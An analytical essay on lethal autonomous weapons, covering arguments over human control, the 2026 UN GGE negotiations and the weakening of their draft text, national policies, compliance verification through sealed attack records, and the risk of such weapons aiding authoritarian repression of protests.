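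Asaro's more practical answer is that a machine that identifies targets better than soldiers do can advise a person, who then decides. If the person follows the advice when it is good, the 15 people survive and a human being still makes each decision. The conflict returns only when human review makes the results worse, because the reviewer is too slow or overrules correct advice. In that case, the most reasonable position seems to be that of Purves and colleagues, who hold that the lack of a moral agent counts against the machine but that saving enough innocent lives would outweigh it. It is still unknown whether any autonomous weapon would save that many.

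### Why ban weapons that people trigger?

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, rather than allow them under supervision. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended adding such a ban to the draft UN text. It would cover weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

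Most of the ICRC's reasons are practical. It cites the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, and warns that if armies acquire these weapons, police forces may too. Human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A target profile can describe a person's appearance, but it can hardly establish that there is no less forceful way to stop them. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also obtain or modify the weapons.

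Human Rights Watch relies more directly on dignity, arguing that machines would kill without the human capacity to understand or respect the value of a life. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (November 2026), it warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

Supervision is a poor substitute for a ban because someone may surrender seconds before a strike. To protect that person reliably, a supervisor would need a clear view, enough time and the freedom to refuse. A supervisor with all three could choose the target, so the army would gain little by letting the weapon do it. Heyns adds that a high enough risk of misuse may justify banning a weapon even if some uses of it would be lawful. States reached that conclusion about anti-personnel mines.

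The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman think a ban on autonomous weapons would be unworkable, because they expect autonomy to arrive in small steps, and could sacrifice weapons that protect civilians. They also say that the objection to removing human moral agents is a principle that people either accept or reject. Asaro answers that gradual change is a reason to draw a line early, and that the principle is already implicit in laws that call for human judgement.

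Other critics would wait to see how the weapons perform. Sparrow replies that their performance is irrelevant if using them is disrespectful in itself. That reply doesn't apply to the ICRC's practical reasons, which depend on how the weapons perform and who gets them. If sensors could reliably recognise surrender and injury, the case against using these weapons on a battlefield would be weaker, but the concerns about policing and proliferation would remain.

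The dignity argument also doesn't support the line the ICRC wants to draw, because the ICRC would still permit autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, whose crews have as much dignity as the ammunition carrier. A defender of the line could say that a tank's profile describes a vehicle, so nobody in the crew dies for matching a description of a human body. Heyns cannot accept that answer, because he thinks an autonomous attack treats its incidental victims even more clearly as objects than its intended ones. His argument implies that an autonomous attack on a crewed tank would be wrong too.

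## What do states and international law now require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so nothing yet obliges states to accept the ICRC's proposed ban on using them to target people. Armies must follow the general law of war and their own governments' policies. The report the GGE adopted in September 2026 lists shared principles and measures for states, but it is not a treaty.

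### Does the law already require human control?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must check the target and limit civilian harm beforehand, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

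The article does not mention human control. The argument that it implies such control starts from who owes these duties. Under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A person can't carry out the duties without some idea of what the weapon will do and some means of limiting it. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC concluded from this at the GGE's final session that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC regards this as a requirement of existing law.

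Other states accept much of this reasoning but emphasise judgement. Britain told the same meeting that Article 57 calls for judgements about expected effects and military advantage, and that "measures of control" put those judgements into effect. Some of these measures apply to people and others to the machine. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It argued that this would amount to constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

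Pakistan had drawn a useful distinction between judgement and control a year earlier, which *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, explains. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those judgements by starting the attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. Hardly any state denies that people must make these judgements, but states disagree about how long people must remain able to act on them.

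Article 51 of the same protocol partly supports the ICRC. It treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires. Attackers must therefore limit a weapon's effects, and it is hard to see how they could do so without controlling the weapon in some sense. But the article leaves open whether all the limits can be set before launch.

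The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as legally required, but states disagree about which rules have that status.

In cases that no treaty covers, the law of war still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", a formula that the preamble of the CCW repeats. Campaigners therefore cite opinion polls. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2021, about 62% of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. But the answers depend on the question. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became much more willing to use such weapons if doing so would protect US troops. A general question about machines that kill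 by themselves also doesn't measure whether people would accept a munition confined to an empty desert for twenty minutes.

### How the wording on control changed

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. Paragraph 6 of its third part, as it stood in December 2025, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons complied with international law. Paragraph 7 listed measures by which states "should" achieve this:

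- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention, including through learning during use
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects"

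The chair revised the text on 5 June 2026 and copied it into a draft report on 7 July, where the requirement became paragraph 36, with measures (a) to (d). The ICRC urged states to keep all of that detail. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to adopt the draft as written or in a stronger form.

Delegates then made many changes in the last week. The chair presented the outcome to a preparatory meeting for the November conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the adopted report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. 한겨레21 compared the June text, which the July draft reproduced, with the version released on 14 September.

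| Element | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Use only against military objects | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | No |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Not in these terms | Yes | No |
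| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Yes | Yes | No |
| No major change of mission without a human | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the accounts conflict. 한겨레21 lists the clause among the deletions, but hours before the adoption Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. Either delegates removed the clause that evening or a reworded version survived.

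Delegations argued for days about reversing the main phrase, "human judgement and control". Israel wanted the change because the phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that a person controls the weapon continuously while it operates. Israel said that in practice people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Portugal and Pakistan preferred the old order. In the new order, "human" qualifies only "judgement", so a reader could take "control" to include control by machines. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of a broader set of controls.

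Greece accepted the new phrase because the proposed text made clear that humans exercise the control. But that text let them do so "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh feared that human involvement would become remote or procedural. That fear is reasonable because, on the most permissive reading, the crew of the radar-hunting munition exercises indirect control for all nine hours by having chosen the search zone.

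States also disagreed about how binding the measures were. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary from case to case. It also noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Canada said the measures were neither existing obligations nor cumulative. If Canada is right, a state could choose which measures to apply.

### Who wanted the safeguards removed?

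The limit on targets was the first to be dropped. In its August paper, the ICRC calls for limiting targets to objects that are military *by nature* and cites the December text as an earlier version of this limit. But the December clause covers "military objects" in general, which could include a civilian bus while soldiers are riding in it, so the limit had already been loosened before the June revision removed it. The chair attributed that revision to the discussions and proposals of the March session but did not name the states behind each change. The ICRC asked for the stricter wording again in September and did not get it.

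Israel and the United States objected to another clause in the July draft, which would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Israel proposed keeping only "limit". It argued that the law expects attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the likely harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States opposed the whole clause as redundant, since another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria found the concerns hard to understand, because the clause reflected existing law and had long been in the text without objection.

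The American and Israeli objections are hard to reconcile, because the clause couldn't both go beyond existing law and be redundant. If it was redundant, keeping it would have done no harm. Israel has a point about the wording, since Article 51 refers to limiting effects, not anticipating them. But a commander can hardly choose sensible limits without anticipating what the weapon will do within them.

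Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative then offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and being able to reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. None of the four requirements appears in the adopted report. The chair's summary includes a weaker requirement, that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

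On 3 September, the chair personally removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address the danger that a buyer might pass such weapons on to others.

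Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, argues that the UN has defined autonomous weapons but weakened the control over them. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, was more hopeful. It considered the UN text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, even though the text did not reflect all the progress of the talks. Both judgements seem right, since a treaty could restore what the text lost, but negotiators now have to start without it.

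### What did states commit themselves to?

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye asked the chair to record its understanding of the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that wherever the text uses "must", it restates obligations that a state already has. Because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it did not accept that these passages reflect customary law binding on everyone.

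Türkiye added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Of these two functions, only self-protection is controversial, because a drone might protect itself by shooting at the person who is aiming at it.

Türkiye's reading does not bind the other 127 governments, but they cannot challenge it in court because the adopted report creates no legal obligations of its own. Under the same wording, Austria can say that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Consensus was possible partly because each side could keep its own view of control.

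The report has some practical value. A government that buys an autonomous weapon can no longer easily claim that nobody knows what the term means, and its critics can ask which of the listed measures it applies.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its text and decide the next steps by consensus. By then, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 parties among them. That is just over half, and under consensus any one of the other parties can block a decision.

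The parties were already far apart at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol that would bind the states that joined it, and said more deliberation would not settle anything. It complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. It called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take and the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

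China's position was less clear. It supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which commits it to very little. Not all European governments shared Austria's position either. Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not call for a treaty. In the GGE, Switzerland had sought a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the others, while France had stressed that the text was a collection of elements for a possible instrument and not a treaty.

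The conference ended on 21 November with a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, which *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia. They agreed to begin developing international rules but did not settle whether those rules would be legally binding.

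Leaving the legal form open creates a problem because states negotiate differently when they expect the words to bind them. A government may accept strict wording in a political declaration, then fight every clause if the text starts to become a treaty. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged states to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

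States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and three voted against. In negotiations outside the CCW, a few objectors could not block a strong text, but they could refuse to join the treaty, as the United States, Russia and China did with both earlier ones. A ban that the main producers of military drones ignored might still stigmatise the weapons, as the mine treaty did, though mines were easier for rich armies to give up.

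### What does the American directive require?

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept the 2012 requirement that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate" human judgment. Developers must test these weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator.

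Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against objects such as missiles when attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles to the exemptions. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

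The directive does not require anyone to approve each target, watch the weapon or keep a radio link to it. It does not prohibit any type of weapon either. A weapon that selects people as targets has to go through the senior review, but it can pass. If a commander intended the radar-hunting munition to search for nine hours over a zone that included the town's streets, its dive beside the school could still fall within the time and area limits. The crew might have broken the law of war by taking poor precautions, but that would not mean the weapon's design had broken the directive. The directive is also an internal policy, so the defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, and a victim's family cannot enforce it.

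The American directive's strength is its procedure, which requires named officials to approve a weapon before soldiers receive it. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British defence ministry's 2022 policy, states a firmer principle but sets out less procedure. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. The second option would permit many of the weapons that the American directive permits.

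China's published position sounds stricter but covers fewer weapons. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they are indiscriminate, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to qualify, adding an off switch would exclude it, and the radar-hunting munition would be excluded because it doesn't learn.

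### Weapons reviews and software updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether the use of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt would break international law in some or all circumstances. These reviews are the closest thing to an existing inspection regime for autonomous weapons, but each state reviews its own weapons. It need not publish the result or even confirm that the review took place.

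The December 2025 text encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It listed reviews and tests that states should carry out "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the GGE to delete those words so that the whole list could become the basis for legal rules. Türkiye took the opposite position, that each state conducts the reviews according to its own obligations, which may be slight for a state outside the protocol.

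A single review made sense when a weapon left the factory in its final form, but a drone's targeting software can change overnight. Suppose a reviewer approves a drone whose operator must confirm each target, and an update later allows it to attack if the operator doesn't answer within ten seconds. The hardware is the same, but the drone has become an autonomous weapon. The June text would have had states review any modification that affected how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. According to 한겨레21, that clause is also missing from the adopted report. Parties to the protocol could still treat a major update as a new weapon, and probably should, but the adopted report gives them no agreed rule to cite.

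### Could anyone check compliance?

Inspectors verify older arms treaties by counting and measuring missiles and looking for silos in satellite images. They would struggle to verify a rule on human control, because a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may differ by a few lines of code. A state could show inspectors the compliant version and load the other after they left. Most governments would probably refuse to show the code. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share source code or training data.

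Some evidence is available without any cooperation. The missing antennas on the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia indicated that no pilot was flying them by radio. But this works only for weapons that have no radio link, because a drone with an antenna may still have chosen its own target.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who campaign for arms control, proposed another approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Their idea is to check individual attacks after the event, with records that a state seals at the time. In outline, it works like this:

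1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw and did, with the time of each step.
2. The state runs the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single frame of video would produce a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the video.
3. The state gives the code to an international body straight away and keeps the record secret.
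4. If someone later disputes the attack, the state shows the record to inspectors, who calculate the code again. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the state sealed it.

The method lets a state protect its secrets until there is a reason to look, and stops it from inventing a human decision after a scandal breaks. Inspectors could also ask for records at random. If a fraction *f* of the recorded attacks had no human decision, and inspectors open *k* records, the chance that they find at least one such attack is roughly

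$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If one attack in a hundred broke the rule, inspectors who opened 100 records would have a 63% chance of finding a violation, and opening 300 would raise that to 95%. An army that makes thousands of strikes a month would therefore have to open only a small share of its files. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise any violation they see and that the state has sealed an honest record of every attack.

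Neither assumption is reliable. A matching code proves a record's age but not its accuracy, so a state could have software generate a convincing record of an operator's session during the attack and seal it immediately. Such fraud would still be possible under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, but it would take more work, particularly if inspectors could compare the record with wreckage, satellite images or the enemy's own video.

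The state might also leave an attack out of its records. Inspectors who sample the records at random wouldn't find the omission, so they would have to learn of the strike from someone else and then ask why it had no code. That is feasible for a missile that hits a hospital, but not for one of several thousand small drones that explode along a front line on the same day. If both armies buy the same parts, the wreckage might not show whose drone it was.

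Inspectors also cannot detect a capability from sealed records if the army has not yet used it. A government could comply for years while keeping an autonomous mode ready for a major war. Once that war began, the government might stop sending codes, and inspectors would learn only that the arrangement had collapsed.

An accurate record would show what was on the screen and how many seconds the operator took to press the button, but it would not settle whether the operator exercised judgement. Such a record would still reveal more than anyone outside the Israeli military knows about the reviews of Lavender's targets. A treaty would also have to specify how much review is enough. States would have to accept the record-keeping too, and in September they could not agree to keep the word "traceability" in a non-binding report.

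## What if the people in control are authoritarian?

Suppose a president who has cancelled an election faces a general strike. The interior ministry uses armed drones whose software compares faces in a crowd with a list of strike leaders. The operator understands the software, watches a clear video feed, spends ten minutes checking each match, and then fires. A log records the operator's name and the minister's order.

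This is good human control by most of the proposed standards. Roff and Moyes start from two premises, neither of which concerns what the person is trying to achieve. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the drones at L2, a level they normally accept, because software suggests targets and a person chooses. The tracking condition is met if the relevant reasons are the government's, but not if they are the reasons behind the law. The same ambiguity arose with the callous commander.

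Human control means that the weapon does what somebody decided, which does not make the killing legitimate. If the targets come from an authoritarian government's list of people to kill, better control only makes their deaths more certain. Requiring a human operator still leaves one person who could refuse, but the value of that depends on how often people refuse and whether refusing changes the outcome.

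### Why rulers need people who will shoot

Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, quotes David Hume's remark that a despot might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Guards' opinions have decided some uprisings, though popular accounts make this sound simpler than it was.

In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin and thousands of supporters gathered at the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit later said they had refused to storm the building. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, the assault never took place, and the coup collapsed within three days.

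In a similar legend from Tunisia's revolution of January 2011, General Rachid Ammar refused President Ben Ali's order to fire on protesters. Later accounts cast doubt on whether Ben Ali ever gave that order. It is clearer that the police shot protesters for weeks, the army largely held its fire, and Ben Ali fled.

In Beijing in 1989, a general's refusal to obey orders did not stop the crackdown. In May, crowds surrounded army lorries, argued with the soldiers and stopped them from reaching the centre. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead it into the city. His superiors replaced him, and on the night of 3 June soldiers from the 38th Army were among those who fired on civilians. A military court sent Xu to prison for five years.

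Armed machines would have mattered differently in each case. The Beijing crowds could not have argued with a drone, and nobody would have had to replace Xu. In Moscow, machines might have replaced the Alpha unit, but the plotters would still have needed the nerve to order an assault. Ben Ali already had police who would shoot, but part of his difficulty was that he had too few.

A ruler may not have to replace many soldiers with machines to prevent a mass refusal to fire. Suppose the first of ten commanders will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on. All ten refuse. If a machine replaces the first commander, the other nine obey because none of them will refuse first. Real armies are less orderly, and a ruler seldom knows who would refuse first, but that uncertainty is a reason to let machines fire the first shots.

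Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes Asaro's warning that "threatened automated violence" could keep tyrants in power with little or no shooting. Protesters can hope that conscripts will hesitate to fire, but many will stay at home if they know that machines won't hesitate, so there may be no massacre to condemn.

Soldiers can also do less than their orders allow without openly refusing. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law of war better than people do. They think the freedom to hold back force that the law permits is essential to human dignity, and they expect machines to use all the force they are authorised to use. Their argument is about war, but it seems at least as strong when an emergency decree authorises far too much force.

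### How much do defections matter?

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) provides the best-known figures. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. By this measure, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

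They counted a defection only when the security forces' execution of orders broke down on a large scale, so a few deserters would not qualify. Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns in the analysis, they report that defections made success 46 times more likely. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a campaign had a 50% chance of success without defections, multiplying its odds by 46.5 would raise that chance to about 98%, slightly less than double.

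Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. If machines had prevented those defections and every one of those campaigns had failed as a result, the success rate would have fallen from 53% to about 25% (0.53 × 0.48). This is a rough worst-case estimate, and the true loss would probably have been smaller, since some of those campaigns would have won anyway. But the estimate leaves out campaigns that people would never have started against armed machines.

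The other 48% succeeded without large-scale defections in the security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth point out that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials changed sides even though soldiers did not. Armed drones cannot collect taxes or run the railways, so a ruler with plenty of drones would still be hurt by strikes and disobedient civil servants.

It is also uncertain how much defections contribute to success. Soldiers may desert a ruler because the ruler is already losing, and the data do not record which came first. The data probably also omit small movements that a government crushed early. Nonviolent campaigns did not produce significantly more defections than violent ones, although Stephan and Chenoweth had expected them to.

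The figures are less secure because of a dispute about *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that followed the article. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found misreported results and concluded that the data give no clear basis for claiming that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. The book's page now carries an erratum and corrected tables dated April 2026. The dispute is mainly about peaceful against violent methods, which matters less here than the effect of defections. Even so, the 46.5 is best read as a sign of a strong association.

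### What soldiers get in return for repression

Rulers make concessions to secure obedience even when nobody refuses orders. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013) analyses the relationship between a dictator and the army as a bargain. A dictator who faces mass, organised and possibly violent opposition needs the army, because no other force can defeat it. The army knows this and demands more independence and a say in policy. If the government breaks the agreement, the army threatens to intervene.

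The model predicts that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the ruler hardly needs the army, so the army has little leverage. If it is very large, the ruler has to concede most of what the army wants, which leaves less to fight over. Svolik reports that data on military interventions support the prediction. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) note that the military was involved in almost half of the leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008.

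If machines could put down an uprising, the ruler would depend less on the generals. That isn't entirely bad, because generals often use their leverage to enrich themselves or take power. But it also removes a group whose interests the ruler has to consider, and the public gains nothing unless it has some other way to constrain the government.

None of this evidence involves armed machines. Svolik's model assumes that the army is the only force able to defeat a mass uprising, and nobody knows whether drones could do it. Dispersing one crowd is much easier than holding a hostile city for months.

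### What Chinese police bought after protests

Most evidence about machines and repression comes from studies of surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats, with government contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

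Testing whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder, because places with more unrest buy more technology, and a simple comparison might make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Some combinations of conditions, such as thunder and poor visibility, help predict whether unrest elsewhere in China will also break out in a particular place. They tested whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

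Increasing the stock of the technology by one standard deviation reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and combining facial recognition with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Similar technology bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects well-run local governments. The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, though, and in some versions of the analysis it only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance.

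The study shows that an authoritarian government buys this technology in response to unrest and benefits from it. But a police officer still has to arrest the protester a camera identifies, and officers who would detain a neighbour might not shoot one. Surveillance could even reduce the demand for armed machines by stopping protests before anyone has to fire. The most direct connection between surveillance and autonomous weapons is technical, because software that identifies people for arrest can also identify targets for a weapon.

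### Why the law for police is stricter

The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy fighters because of the side they fight for, even if they pose no threat at that moment. Police have no such enemy. According to JURIST, Heyns told the UN in 2014 that a state's relationship with the people under its protection is very different from its relationship with its enemies in war. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* similarly contrasts the duty to "individuate" force under human rights law with the room that the law of war leaves for killing by category.

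| | Law of war | Human rights law in policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a target of lethal force? | Enemy fighters, unless they have surrendered or are wounded | Someone who threatens life, when lethal force is strictly unavoidable |
| What does proportionality compare? | Civilian harm and military advantage | The force used and the seriousness of the threat |
| Must officials try milder means first? | Generally not against enemy fighters | Yes, as far as possible |

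A target profile suits the first set of rules much better than the second, which requires judging a person's intentions and what would happen if the officer did something else. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not reliably make these judgements. An officer listens to tone of voice, considers a suspect's mental state and tries to calm them down. People may also behave strangely in front of an armed robot, and its software might mistake their fear for aggression. The claim that machines are unlikely to defuse a standoff looks less certain now that language models can hold long conversations, but nobody knows whether a frightened person with a knife would listen to an armed machine.

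Police may also fire in self-defence, but a robot has no life to defend, so it could lawfully shoot only to protect other people. That would leave it few occasions to shoot. A cautious police force might like this restriction, but a ruler who wants to clear a square would not be buying the robot to protect people.

Protests are the hardest case for a machine because marchers may wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons, and peaceful people remain protected when others nearby turn violent. Police are never allowed to use firearms merely to disperse a nonviolent assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that fully autonomous weapons able to use lethal force "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Heyns and Maina Kiai, another UN expert, wanted officials to "remain personally in control" of the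 release of force.

Heyns thought the case against fully autonomous weapons was stronger in policing than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public and their decisions require more personal involvement. He was also wary of drones armed with weapons such as rubber bullets and tear gas. Some of these weapons have killed people, and Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014) cites his report's warning that officials may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to check whether the force is excessive.

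A government can't escape the stricter rules by calling a protest a war, because riots and isolated violence do not amount to armed conflict. Within one country, armed conflict requires organised armed groups and sustained fighting. But the UN text that states adopted in September 2026 refers to the law applicable in armed conflict, so it gives striking workers little protection. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers policing.

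These rules require more than human control. The operator in the president's interior ministry controls every shot and still breaks them, because the strike leaders threaten nobody's life. Domestic law may not help either. Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* called for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police use of force up to international standards. International rules can still give an exporter grounds to refuse a sale or a police officer grounds to refuse an order, but a ruler who controls the courts has little reason to fear those rules.

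### Export, capture and adaptation

An abusive government can buy armed machines instead of developing them. Beraja and colleagues found that in China, a first police contract following local unrest roughly tripled a facial-recognition firm's likelihood of starting to export. Firms also produced about ten more software products over the next two years, some for ordinary commercial customers. Government spending on repression at home thus helped fund products that other governments could buy. A maker of armed drones might benefit similarly, although armed drones have fewer civilian customers.

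Exporters can require a buyer to promise that weapons are for national defence, but the promise doesn't bind the next president. It is also hard to tell from the hardware whether a weapon is for defence or repression, because the same drone can guard a border or a ruler's palace.

Weapons also change hands in war. Islamic State captured large numbers of American-supplied vehicles and guns from the Iraqi army in 2014, and the Taliban took over much of the Afghan army's equipment in 2021. Complicated weapons often deteriorate after capture because their new owners lack trained crews and spare parts. Autonomy removes part of that obstacle, since a drone that flies and aims itself takes less skill to use. Encryption and remote locks can make captured weapons less useful. But the computer from the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so anyone who recovered a similar one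 could study its software and perhaps copy it.

The modified weapons that the ICRC fears could originally have been designed for targets other than people. Someone can retrain software that tracks vehicles on video to track people, and the guidance modules in Ukraine cost as little as $50. Even if a manufacturer sells a drone that waits for an operator's approval, the buyer may remove that step.

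Authoritarian control weakens any safeguard that exists only in software. Hardware limits, such as a warhead that is effective against other drones but weak against people, would be harder to undo, though they would not stop a government with its own engineers.

### Do autocrats need machines at all?

Most rulers who want to shoot protesters can find people to do it. They recruit guards from loyal regions or ethnic groups, bring in units from far away, and pay them well. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, says that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. Not all of them failed because soldiers obeyed, but with a failure rate this high, it is hard to argue that protesters can now depend on soldiers refusing to shoot.

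A ruler's policy can still fail when troops obey, though. In November 1991, Indonesian soldiers fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people while a British filmmaker recorded it. Stephan and Chenoweth call the massacre the major turning point for the independence movement, which went on to seek allies among Indonesians and foreign governments. East Timor became independent in 2002. A ruler who used drones instead of soldiers could face the same outrage over a massacre.

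The objection is right about the typical crackdown. But autonomous weapons would make the most difference in the few crackdowns where troops waver, which is when a government is most likely to fall. They could therefore matter a great deal even if they changed the outcome of only one crackdown in ten.

Machines still need people to charge the drones, update the software and compile the list of faces. Beraja and colleagues found that police in China hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This suggests that the technology replaces some staff on the street and increases the need for more highly skilled staff.

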